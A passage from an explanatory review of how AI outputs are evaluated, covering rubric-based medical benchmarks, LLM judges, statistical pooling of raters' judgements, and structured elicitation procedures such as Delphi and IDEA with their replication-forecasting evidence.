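Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave every case in *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark, exactly 30 criteria. In a pilot, shorter lists missed important content and longer ones included minor details. A physician other than the author reviewed each of the 2,500 cases, and senior clinicians audited about a fifth of those that remained after an initial screening. Some criteria cover general matters such as communication and safety, but about 42% appear in only one case. Many of the case-specific ones name a particular drug, dose or test result.

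Two separate groups of physicians, one mostly residents and the other mostly more senior attending physicians, then marked the same answers from 11 models. Across 82,500 pairs of verdicts, macro F1 between the groups averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on the model. Since each group marked roughly half the criteria as met, this average corresponds to raw agreement of about 77% and a kappa of about 0.54.

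Raw agreement was almost the same as in HealthBench, but agreement beyond chance was clearly higher. Criteria that name a specific dose may be easier to mark than general ones about behaviour. The benchmarks also differ in language, raters and answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the criteria.

Agreement was lowest for answers by Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Zheng and colleagues found that the difficult cases often involved plausible answers that hinted at an emergency threshold or a follow-up plan without stating it, so physicians had to decide whether the hint was enough. But different numbers of physicians marked each model's answers, so some of the differences between models may come from the raters.

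Physicians' own answers scored poorly here too. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases, and other physicians found that these answers met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. The 11 models met between 39.6% and 52.1%, according to an LLM judge that was stricter than the physicians. The physicians' advice was not necessarily worse, because a doctor who tells a patient to go to hospital immediately may sensibly leave out most of a 30-item list, whereas models tend to write long answers that mention more of the items. Length can affect rubric scores so much that *InclusionMed* (2026), which includes HealthBench Professional among its tests, reports a score adjusted for length.

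Zheng and colleagues used the physicians' average as a threshold. An answer that meets fewer than ten criteria gets no credit, one that meets ten gets 1/21 of full credit, and one that meets all thirty gets full credit. The threshold prevents a model from earning a respectable average with a few easy points in every answer. Models met 60.2% of the general criteria but only 38.8% of those about the clinical content of a case.

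### From interviews to editorial standards

Experts often find it easier to say that an answer is bad than to write down the rule it breaks. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, therefore starts with interviews (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*). Senior experts look at the same AI outputs and explain their verdicts. Interviewers ask which details the experts noticed, how the output compares with others, and what would have changed their minds. A small team looks for reasoning that recurs across the interviews and turns it into editorial standards, each with a rating scale and space for the rater's reasons. Other experts try the standards on examples, and the team revises any that these experts apply inconsistently.

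Goldfarb and colleagues tested this on AI answers about the news. The interviews produced a flowchart for judging neutrality, which starts with the kind of request the user made. If the user asked for an argument in favour of one side, a one-sided answer counts as neutral and a refusal doesn't. Raters also assign each citation to one of six source types, such as scholarly or commercial, and mark whether the outlet is state-controlled.

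| Standard | Agreement between two experts (Krippendorff's alpha) | AI judge against expert consensus (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutrality | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The two experts who rated the sources hadn't helped to develop the standards, so their agreement suggests that newcomers can apply them. But no group rated the same material without the standards, so the study doesn't show whether the standards increased agreement. Even without them, it may be easy to tell whether a citation is a scholarly article.

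The study compared AI judges with and without expert guidance. The guided judge agreed with the experts on which sources were poor with a kappa of 0.79, while judges that wrote their own rubrics reached 0.30 and 0.03. Goldfarb and colleagues take this as evidence that expert reasoning is essential. But "poor" was defined partly by the experts' own categories, including state control, and nobody had told the unguided judges about them. Even the guided judge's scores for the overall quality of sources in a response had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' scores.

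### Whether clearer criteria give better judgements

Clearer criteria should help raters agree, but the raters may then agree on the wrong interpretation. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested this with five LLM judges. They split rubrics into clauses and identified those the judges disagreed on most. A language model then rewrote these clauses without access to any human ratings. For comparison, it rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way.

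The results for news summaries, which experts had already rated, were:

| Rubric | Agreement among the judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed clauses made the judges agree more with one another but did not detectably change their agreement with the experts. Suppose a rubric for the antibiotic answer includes the clause "mentions interactions". Some judges might accept general advice to ask a pharmacist about other medicines, while others require the answer to name antacids. Rewriting the clause can make them all choose the first reading, but if the pharmacist who wrote the original meant the second, they will all be applying the wrong one.

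The study doesn't rule out a small benefit, since the confidence interval for the change in agreement with experts runs from −0.037 to 0.021. Han and Kim also found no clear effect on HealthBench, but they rewrote only 5 of its 34 criteria, which covered 15% of the test items. They recommend using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, then using some human ratings or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

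Breaking a rubric into smaller questions doesn't reliably help LLM judges either. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on essays, biology questions and attempts to make models misbehave. A single plain rubric came closest to the experts' grades, and splitting it into separate criteria did consistently worse than simpler methods. But Han and Kim cite a study by Huynh and colleagues in which models agreed better with people when the models judged each criterion separately. Huynh and colleagues also found that examples helped and complexity hurt.

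The evidence on human raters is less direct. *ExecRubrics* (2026) summarises research on educational assessment that found that raters given vague criteria interpret them differently or fall back on a general impression, and that raters often need practice or worked examples to use a rubric well. A written form does not guarantee agreement. Shah and colleagues cite a study by Walker and colleagues in which raters in an emergency department had near-zero agreement when using the PDQI-9, a standard form for rating clinical notes. The three psychiatrists who scored chatbot replies also agreed poorly, although they shared a rubric and had practised beforehand.

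In HealthBench, differences between the 34 consensus criteria explain only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in physicians' disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found slightly more disagreement on criteria that call for a value judgement, but the wording and length measures they tested explained only about 1% of it. This suggests that rewriting these criteria would achieve little. However, OpenAI had chosen criteria that physicians supported, and badly written ones might have caused much more disagreement.

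None of these studies randomly assigned people to rate the same outputs with and without a checklist. Such an experiment would need planted errors to measure accuracy as well as agreement.

### Faults that no criterion names

Suppose the chatbot corrects the antibiotic dose and adds the warning about antacids, but also tells the patient to stop taking her blood pressure tablets. Two raters using the pharmacist's rubric would agree on full marks, because the answer meets both of her criteria and she didn't include one for advice she hadn't expected.

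Penalties solve this only for faults that the authors foresee. In Shah and colleagues' study, every criterion begins with "Reward for" and has a positive weight, so an invented diagnosis lowers a note's score only if it breaks one of the listed requirements. The researchers argue that case-specific rubrics detect invented content well because each criterion corresponds to something in the patient's record or the conversation. That correspondence helps when a note distorts or omits a real detail, but an invented detail has no counterpart in either source.

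*ClinConsensus* has no penalties and gives all criteria equal weight, a limitation that Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. An answer that fails one criterion by recommending a lethal dose but meets the other 29 still gets 20/21 of the credit (95%). If none of the 30 criteria covers the dose, an answer recommending that dose can get 100%.

Authors can add a general criterion, such as "contains no unsafe advice". Raters must then decide what is unsafe, which brings back some of the disagreement that specific criteria were meant to avoid. Authors can instead ask raters for an overall verdict and comments alongside the rubric. Answers that score well on the rubric but get a poor verdict are the best place to look for missing criteria.

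Shah and colleagues recommend collecting user comments to find failures that a fixed rubric misses. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses and that researchers turn the physicians' feedback into rubrics. A new criterion can catch a fault when it recurs, but someone first has to notice the fault in a review that isn't limited to the existing criteria.

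## Pooling independent judgements

A reviewer who can comment on anything in an AI's answer may still overlook its advice to stop taking blood pressure tablets. If several people review the answer separately, at least one of them is more likely to notice, but someone then has to combine their judgements. Pooling does this by a fixed rule, such as a vote or an average, without discussion among the reviewers.

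### Votes and averages

Suppose three raters each give the right verdict on 70% of answers, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The vote is therefore right about 78% of the time, and with five such raters it would be right 84% of the time. But if each rater is right only 45% of the time, a vote of three is right about 43% of the time and a vote of five about 41%. This is Condorcet's jury theorem: a majority vote is more accurate than a single rater when raters are usually right, and less accurate when they are usually wrong.

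The same raters can be usually right about most answers and usually wrong about the dangerous ones. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, only a quarter to a third of physicians adequately corrected the errors in AI-drafted replies. Suppose each of three raters notices a wrong dose 30% of the time and wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers:

| Rule for rejecting an answer | Wrong doses caught | Correct answers rejected |
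|---|---|---|
| A single rater objects | 30% | 5% |
| At least two of three object | 22% | 0.7% |
| At least one of three objects | 66% | 14% |

The majority vote catches fewer wrong doses than a single rater, but it is more accurate overall as long as fewer than about a third of the answers contain a wrong dose. Organisers who worry more about missed errors than wasted effort should recheck any answer that even one rater objects to.

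Organisers can instead average raters' scores and probabilities. Suppose three raters put the chance that an answer is correct at 20%, 40% and 90%, and it turns out to be wrong. Their Brier penalties are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.81, which average 0.34. The average of their estimates is 50%, which has a penalty of 0.25. The penalty for the average estimate is never higher than the raters' average penalty, even if their errors are correlated, and the difference equals the variance of their estimates (here 0.09). The average estimate can easily do worse than the best rater, but organisers rarely know beforehand who that is.

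Some of this gain requires no knowledge. People who pick probabilities at random have an average penalty of 0.33, but the average of many random picks is 50%, which has a penalty of 0.25. Researchers should therefore check that the pooled judgement's penalty is lower than both 0.25 and the average rater's penalty. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) cites critics who argue that a crowd's advantage over a randomly selected forecaster is often modest, and that striking successes have attracted too much attention.

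### Errors that raters share

Raters' mistakes are seldom fully independent. If the errors of n raters have equal variance s², and the correlation between any two raters' errors is r, the error variance of their average is

s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding raters shrinks only the second term. The table gives the error variance of the average as a share of one rater's.

| Raters | r = 0 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
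| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 20% | 44% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% |
| 50 | 2% | 31% |

If the correlation between raters' errors is r = 0.3, averaging any number of raters cannot bring the error variance below 30% of a single rater's. Averaging five of these raters reduces the variance as much as averaging about 2.3 independent ones, and averaging a thousand reduces it as much as averaging about 3.3. The variance also excludes any constant error, such as leniency that all the raters share on every item.

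Raters might share errors because they found the same web page or trusted the same polished prose. Researchers can't estimate the correlation between raters' errors (r) from their agreement alone, so they need items with known answers, such as outputs with planted errors.

Panels of LLM judges have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that correlated errors reduce nine models to the equivalent of about two independent votes. In the formula above, that would correspond to an r of about 0.44. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), models repeated a blind comparison of AI tools that medical specialists had already made. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which tool was best but not about the order of the rest. Even a panel of models had an average correlation of −0.067 with the specialists.

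### Choosing weights

A pooling rule can give some raters more influence than others.

| Rule | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Only the judgements | Most raters are wrong about the item |
| Stated confidence | A confidence rating or range from each rater | Confident raters are no more accurate than others |
| Cooke's method | Test questions with known answers | The questions are too few, or unlike the real task |
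| Dawid and Skene's method | Many items, each with several raters | Raters share errors, or quality doesn't fall into distinct classes |
| "Surprisingly popular" rule | Each rater's prediction of the others' answers | Informed raters don't realise that others will miss the point |

If organisers knew each rater's accuracy p, and the raters' errors were independent, the best weight for each rater's vote between two equally likely verdicts would be ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose only one of five raters notices a wrong dose. If her accuracy on such questions is 95% and the others' is 60%, her vote weighs 2.94 and theirs total 1.62, so she wins. If the weights were the percentages themselves, she would lose by 95 to 240.

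In practice, organisers have to estimate p. The easiest way is to ask raters how confident they are, but a rater can be 95% confident whether she looked up the dose or misremembers it. Weighting raters equally avoids this problem. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes five procedures for obtaining estimates from health experts. One of them, from the Medical Research Council, uses equal weights by default.

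Cooke's method first tests the experts on "seed" questions whose answers the organisers know. Experts usually answer with ranges, and they get more weight if the true values fall inside their ranges about as often as they should and the ranges are narrow enough to be informative. Soares and colleagues describe a project on future antibiotic resistance that used ten seed questions about resistance rates in earlier periods. For AI outputs, answers with planted errors could serve as seeds. But weights based on only ten right-or-wrong questions would partly reflect luck, because a rater who is right 70% of the time will get anywhere from five to nine of them right in 92% of tests.

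Weighting by test results may add little. Wilkinson and Gould (2026), in *Introducing {aggreCAT}*, pooled 25 experts' estimates of whether the findings of 25 papers would replicate. (The experts gave these estimates in the second round of a group procedure, so they were not fully independent.)

| Weights | Papers classified correctly | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 0.152 |
| By width of the expert's stated range | 84% | 0.137 |
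| By score on an earlier quiz | 84% | 0.148 |
| By number of different reasons given | 84% | 0.154 |

With only 25 papers, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The set also included some infamous replication studies, and Wilkinson and Gould think many participants already knew some of the outcomes. Sophisticated weighting of experts' judgements makes little difference when most of the experts already know the answer.

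In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues weight people by how well their probabilities fit together, which requires neither a test nor a track record. For example, a rater who says an answer has an 80% chance of being safe and a 40% chance of being unsafe would lose influence. In an analysis of six experiments, they found that this weighting could improve accuracy on general knowledge and statistical problems. However, coherence on one task only weakly predicted accuracy on another, so organisers would need to ask linked questions about the item they care about.

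### Estimating error rates without an answer key

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate raters' error rates from their judgements alone. It works roughly as follows:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each rater with these guesses to estimate how often the rater flags wrong answers and how often the rater flags correct ones.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each item is wrong.
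4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Suppose 10% of answers are wrong. A pharmacist flags 80% of wrong answers and 1% of correct ones, while two lay raters each flag 30% and 5%. When only the pharmacist flags an answer, the third step compares two products:

- if the answer is wrong: 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0392
- if the answer is correct: 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0081

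If only the pharmacist flags the answer, the probability that it is wrong is 0.0392 / (0.0392 + 0.0081), or 83%. If only the two lay raters flag it, the probability is 45%. A majority vote would accept the answer in the first case and reject it in the second.

Multiplying the rates in this way assumes that the raters err independently of one another, given the true answer. If most of them share a misconception about the dose, the first guess is wrong, and the second step counts the pharmacist's correct objections as mistakes. The method can then give the pharmacist less weight, even if no other rater is right.

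Organisers can protect against this by including some trusted labels. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark for models that process sound and video, fixed the answers for a trusted subset of items, each with five independent annotations. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) started from 400 human labels when combining two LLM classifiers. Outside information is essential with only two raters, because their answers to a correct-or-incorrect question supply three independent frequencies, while the method has to estimate five unknowns (the share of wrong answers and two error rates per rater).

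In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), Dawid and Skene's method was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority voting. The advantage was still 3.0 to 3.5 points when none of the annotators were adversarial. But the annotators were simulations that voted independently, as the method assumes, so the advantage with real people could be smaller. *AGORA* (2026) points out that the method uses the wrong model when quality varies continuously. It may then do no better than a plain average, and with few items the estimated error rates add noise.

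The "surprisingly popular" rule, which Prelec and colleagues published in 2017, is meant to find the right verdict when only a minority of raters are informed. Raters give a verdict and predict how many others will give each verdict, and the rule picks the one that is more common than predicted. Suppose 30% of raters reject an answer because they know the dose is too high for weak kidneys. They expect most people to miss this and predict 20% rejections, while the other raters see nothing wrong and predict 5%. The average prediction is 9.5%, which is below the actual 30%, so the rule picks rejection.

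The rule can also select a misconception. If 10% of raters reject sound advice because of a medical myth, but raters predict on average that only 4% will reject it, the rule selects rejection. It is also unsuitable for very small panels, because one changed vote in a panel of five shifts the vote share by 20 percentage points. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) extends the rule from single verdicts to rankings.

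### Pooling compared with step-by-step analysis

Organisers could also try to improve each person's reasoning before combining their judgements. US intelligence agencies advise analysts to use structured techniques, including Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The analyst lists the possible explanations in columns and the evidence in rows, rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, and adds up the inconsistencies for each explanation. The explanation with the fewest is supposed to be the most likely.

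Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared ACH and a second step-by-step method, based on Bayes's theorem, with statistical corrections made afterwards. Neither step-by-step method improved accuracy, and ACH made people's probabilities less coherent. The statistical corrections, which were averaging across people and adjusting each person's probabilities to obey the rules of probability, produced large gains. For example, if someone gives three competing explanations 50%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, and the smallest correction subtracts about 6.7 points from each.

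*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020), a follow-up paper, adds two details about the earlier experiment. People using ACH tended to count two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent, especially when the redundancy was easier to see. Pooled judgements were also more accurate before people used ACH than after, and the difference grew with group size. This would happen if ACH led people into the same mistakes, since averaging removes individual errors but not shared ones. In the follow-up experiment, 227 participants judged six cases with less reliable evidence, and again ACH did not make their judgements more coherent.

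These results are a reason not to assume that a structured method necessarily helps, but they don't show that pooling is better than checking an answer claim by claim. The step-by-step methods asked people to weigh evidence they already had. A rater who looks up a dose in a leaflet finds new evidence, which averaging can't supply if none of the raters has read the leaflet.

Rating the quality of written intelligence reports is closer to evaluating AI reports. According to the editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Marcoci and colleagues found that single raters applied US intelligence agencies' writing and reasoning standards unreliably, and that a reliable assessment required at least three raters.

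### Lay crowds and professional fact-checkers

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) tested whether pooled lay judgements can replace expert ones. Like Karvetski and colleagues, they did not study AI outputs. They used 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had selected for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article for up to 30 minutes. 1,128 Americans from an online labour market each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening sentence, and half of these raters also saw the publisher's name. The researchers averaged the ratings of groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

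The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average, and all three chose the same verdict for only 49.3% of the articles. With eight lay raters who saw the publisher, their average rating correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, which was not significantly lower than the fact-checkers' 0.62. With 22 lay raters, the correlation was 0.66, which was significantly higher than 0.62. Ten ratings cost about $0.90 per article.

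This does not mean 22 lay people are better than a fact-checker, because the crowd's score is a correlation with the average of three fact-checkers, whereas 0.62 is the correlation between two individuals. A pooled score is easier to match than one person's, as in the software benchmarks that He and colleagues re-examined. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with the other three as well as they agree with one another, her ratings would correlate with their average at about 0.72. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) also found that majority votes increased agreement, whether the researchers pooled the humans' judgements or the models'.

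A correlation also doesn't measure whether the crowd is too generous overall. When Allen and colleagues used a cut-off to decide which articles were true, a crowd of 26 matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict on 82.6% of articles when the fact-checkers were unanimous, and on 74.2% of the rest. This level of agreement is useful for deciding which posts to show less often, but it leaves many errors if each verdict matters.

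People who scored higher on political knowledge or on a test of analytic thinking agreed more with the fact-checkers. A crowd made up only of such people needed roughly half as many members to agree with the fact-checkers as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. With 26 members, however, it did not do significantly better than an unselected crowd. As the formula for shared error would suggest, individual ability matters less once averaging has removed most of the individual noise.

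Averaging crowd judgements cannot remove misconceptions about particular claims. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) examined the political statements that crowd workers most often misjudged compared with professional fact-checks. Random noise accounted for 27 of 186 answers in the first of four batches and 166 of 220 in the last. The other errors in the first batch seemed to depend on the statement. More raters, or a filter for careless ones, would help far more with the last batch than with the first.

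The results for news may not carry over to AI answers. Readers can often spot a false headline because the story sounds unlikely or they recognise the publisher, but they have neither clue when a fluent paragraph contains a wrong dose. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, lay ratings did not distinguish inaccurate medical replies from doctors' replies, even when averaged.

### Votes on AI outputs

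In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports without knowing which method had produced them. On average, two experts agreed 58% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, which is an optimistic assumption, each expert is right about 70% of the time, and a majority of five would be right 84% of the time. An LLM judge matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs, but with so few pairs, its true rate of agreement could be from about 44% to 97%.

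Lay raters' majority votes can contain information even when individual raters agree no more often than chance. In *But what is your honest answer?* (2025), three raters judged which of two AI responses was more manipulative. Pairs of raters agreed 59% of the time, compared with 60% expected by chance. Yet their majority votes matched an LLM judge on 84.3% of questions that were not tied, compared with 77.4% expected by chance. The votes and the LLM's judgements evidently shared some signal, but without a reference standard, it could be a shared bias.

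For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers rated 900 AI assistant responses on how well each supported users' control over their own decisions, with about five ratings per response. Individual workers agreed only weakly with the average of the others (alpha = 0.32), while OpenAI's o3 agreed more closely with the workers' average (alpha = 0.58). The researchers tended to side with o3 when they reviewed cases where it and the workers disagreed, and they suggest that the workers may have lacked time or knowledge. If so, hiring more of the same workers would have made the average more stable but would not have corrected it.

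Pooling failed most clearly on machine-written summaries that both experts and crowd workers had rated. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that the crowd's median rating had an alpha of −0.35 with the experts on consistency, while an LLM judge, Gemma 3, reached 0.65. The workers' most common score was 4 on each of the four criteria (coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance), whereas the experts' most common score varied. Such a habit can push alpha below zero even if the crowd ranks the summaries in roughly the right order. But the workers also failed to distinguish the criteria from one another, and taking the median of their scores could not correct that.

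Pooling has a different limit when the question has no single right answer. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), four motivated computer science students rated answers to open-ended questions on qualities such as reasoning and organisation. They had clear guidelines, unlimited time and the chance to ask the researchers for clarification, but their agreement was still low, even when one model was much stronger than the other. A vote among four other students might well produce a different winner.

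## Delphi, IDEA and other procedures with rounds

In procedures with rounds, raters judge an item privately, learn what the others thought, and then usually judge it again in private. A vote or an average can only combine what raters already think, but rounds also let them share evidence. For example, a rater who has found the right dose in a leaflet can show it to the others, with less risk that a senior colleague dismisses her point or that everyone stays close to the first speaker's figure.

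The first private judgement records each rater's opinion before anyone can influence it. The second lets raters change or keep their opinions without colleagues watching.

### Four procedures

The oldest of these procedures is Delphi, which forecasters of new technology devised more than half a century ago. It works as follows:

1. A facilitator sends all raters the same questions, and they answer alone and anonymously.
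2. The facilitator summarises the answers and shows each rater how his or her own compare with the group's.
3. The raters answer again, changing their answers if they wish.
4. The facilitator repeats the second and third steps until the answers converge or the planned rounds run out.

In Delphi, the raters never talk to one another. Soares and colleagues report that studies define consensus as anywhere from 51% to 80% agreement, so a six-to-four split counts as consensus under some definitions but not others. The European Food Safety Authority's version of Delphi needs no threshold for consensus because it fixes the number of rounds and combines the final answers mathematically.

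The outcome depends a great deal on what the facilitator passes on. If the raters learn only that the group's median is 80%, the rater who found the leaflet sees that she is an outlier and may move towards the others, who learn nothing about the leaflet. When three melanoma experts used the European version to estimate how often the cancer spreads, they saw one another's reasons as well as the numbers.

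The IDEA protocol adds a conversation. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. repliCATS, a project at the University of Melbourne that uses IDEA to assess scientific papers, gives its participants roughly these instructions:

1. Investigate: read the paper alone. Think of reasons why the claim might fail and give the lowest probability you find credible, then think of reasons why it might hold and give the highest. Only then give a best estimate, and write down your reasoning.
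2. Discuss: look at the other participants' estimates and comments, which appear under names such as Echidna_231, and question one another online or in a meeting.
3. Estimate: submit new numbers privately.

The organisers then aggregate the second estimates with a formula, such as an average. Participants also restate the paper's central claim in their own words, which helps a group notice when two members have been judging different things. They must not mention their job or employer in their comments, though a meeting reveals much of what the animal names hide.

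repliCATS tells participants there is good evidence that giving the bounds first improves the best estimate. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, are more cautious. For one-off events, they call the idea sensible but insufficiently tested.

The Sheffield framework also begins with private estimates, but its goal is a single answer from the whole group. A trained facilitator shows the experts their anonymous estimates, explores the differences and tries to help them agree. If they don't agree, the facilitator asks how a rational, impartial observer would describe the group's views. According to Hanea and colleagues, later versions use an average if this also fails.

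People use the nominal group technique mostly to collect and rank ideas. Participants write down ideas in silence, take turns reading them out one at a time, discuss what each one means, and then privately vote on or rank them. The technique would suit finding what a chatbot's answer has left out, because everyone has to look for omissions before hearing anyone else's.

| Procedure | What raters see before the final judgement | When they talk | Is consensus required? |
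|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | An anonymous summary of the group's answers, sometimes with reasons | Never | Usually the aim, but not in the European version |
| IDEA | Anonymous estimates and reasons | After the first private estimate | No |
| Sheffield framework | Anonymous estimates | After the first private estimate | Yes, if the group can reach it |
| Nominal group technique | A shared list of ideas | After everyone has contributed to the list | No |

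There is little evidence on which procedure works best. Hanea and colleagues knew of no well-powered experiment that compared IDEA, the Sheffield framework and Cooke's method, which weights experts by their performance on test questions.

### One claim through IDEA

For example, the chatbot claims that a patient with reduced kidney function should take two antibiotic tablets every eight hours. The leaflet recommends one, so the claim is wrong. Five raters each estimate the probability that it is correct. Four find the dose familiar. Rater E has found the leaflet's table for reduced kidney function but isn't sure it applies to this patient, so she puts the probability between 5% and 40%, with a best estimate of 20%.

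In one version of the discussion, E quotes the table and the others look it up. Most of them lower their estimates sharply, but D still suspects that the patient's kidneys are only slightly impaired. In another version, A, a senior doctor, says that leaflets are always overcautious, and the others believe him.

| | Before discussion | After, if they check the leaflet | After, if they trust A |
|---|---|---|---|
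| Rater A | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Rater B | 85% | 25% | 90% |
| Rater C | 80% | 40% | 85% |
| Rater D | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| Rater E | 20% | 5% | 60% |
| Average | 69% | 32% | 81% |
| Brier penalty of the average | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 70 points | 55 points | 30 points |

With equal weights, the group's first answer is (90 + 85 + 80 + 70 + 20) / 5 = 69%, which would pass the claim. After checking the leaflet, the group arrives at 32% and rejects the claim. If the raters trust A instead, the average rises to 81%, which is further from the truth than their first answer. Their answers are also closest together in this case, so an organiser who measured success by agreement would pick the least accurate of the three results.

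Private second estimates give E some protection, because she can stay at 20% without having to defend that estimate, but they don't protect the other four from a bad argument they believe.

### The repliCATS validation study

To find out whether discussion usually moves people towards the truth or away from it, researchers need claims they can check afterwards. Most of the evidence comes from forecasts of whether published findings will replicate, meaning that a new study finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

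Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, report that IDEA groups achieved a classification accuracy of 84% and an area under the curve of 0.94 on 25 such findings. An accuracy of 84% means that the pooled estimate was on the correct side of 50% for 21 of the 25 findings. With so few findings, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 64% to 95%.

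The area under the curve measures how well a group's estimates rank claims. The curve plots the share of sound claims that the group accepts against the share of unsound claims that it accepts, at every cut-off. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen sound claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unsound one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two sound claims get 90% and 60%, and two unsound ones get 70% and 20%. Three of the four pairs of a sound and an unsound claim are in the right order, so the area is 0.75. Accuracy at a cut-off of 50% is also 75%, because only the unsound claim with 70% is on the wrong side.

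Accuracy can change while the area under the curve stays the same. If another group gave the same four claims higher estimates of 95%, 80%, 85% and 60%, the order would be unchanged and the area would still be 0.75. But every estimate would now be above 50%, so accuracy would drop to 50%. The area under the curve is more useful for deciding which claims to check first, and accuracy is more useful for deciding whether to accept or reject each one.

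*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment in detail. The researchers started with 341 claims that large replication projects had already tested, mainly in psychology. They kept those with a replication big enough to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect three quarters the size of the original, and removed ten that had attracted media attention. They randomly chose 25 of the 156 people at a 2019 workshop in Rotterdam and formed five groups of five. Every group judged all 25 claims in two days, spending about 15 minutes per claim reading alone and another 15 discussing it.

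The discussion helped on balance:

| Change in a rater's best estimate after discussion | Number of estimates | Average size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the outcome | 254 | 13 points |
| Away from the outcome | 121 | 11 points |
| None | 250 | 0 |

Over all 625 estimates, that is an average gain of about three points. Twenty of the 25 participants became more accurate, and the average Brier penalty fell by 0.03. The improvement is real but modest, and it can't all be credited to discussion, because no comparison group reconsidered the claims without discussing them. These figures also measure individual estimates. The group's averaged answer may have improved less, because averaging already removes much of the error that differs from person to person.

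Accuracy is likely to be lower elsewhere. Most of the papers and participants were from psychology, and participants probably knew some of the outcomes already, as Wilkinson and Gould noted when they pooled these same estimates. The organisers asked anyone who was confident of knowing an outcome not to take part in discussing it, which limited the spread of the answer but didn't remove it from that person's own estimate.

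### One hundred claims from COVID-19 preprints

A later study, *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), avoided the problem of known outcomes by collecting forecasts before anyone had run the replications. It used 100 claims from papers posted early in the pandemic, before peer review. Replication teams later tested 35 of the claims, and 29 of these tests were large enough to use. Nineteen of the 29 claims replicated.

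Two sets of people judged the claims in IDEA groups. The 98 "experienced" participants were mostly graduate students and researchers, and the 88 "beginners" were undergraduates at an American university. The experienced participants knew much more about statistics and research methods, but few could have been experts on the subjects of the claims, such as humour in Italy during lockdown. A separate team ran a survey and a prediction market on the same claims. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a claim replicates, and the price serves as the group's estimate of the probability that it will.

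| Method | Share of the 29 claims classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Experienced groups, before discussion | 69% |
| Experienced groups, after discussion | 64% |
| Beginner groups, before discussion | 59% |
| Beginner groups, after discussion | 66% |
| Survey average, without discussion | 72% |
| Prediction market, final price | 69% |
| Prediction market, opening price | 76% |
| Predicting that every claim replicates | 66% |

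The study didn't test the method in the last row, but its score follows from the 19 successes. After discussion, neither set of groups did better than someone who said yes to everything. The market's opening price, set by a simple rule based on the p-value in the original paper, tied for best with a survey average restricted to five top-ranked forecasters. Trading made the price less accurate. All these differences are small, since one claim changes a score by more than three percentage points, so the table can't show that a survey beats IDEA. It also gives no sign that the rounds were worth the extra effort.

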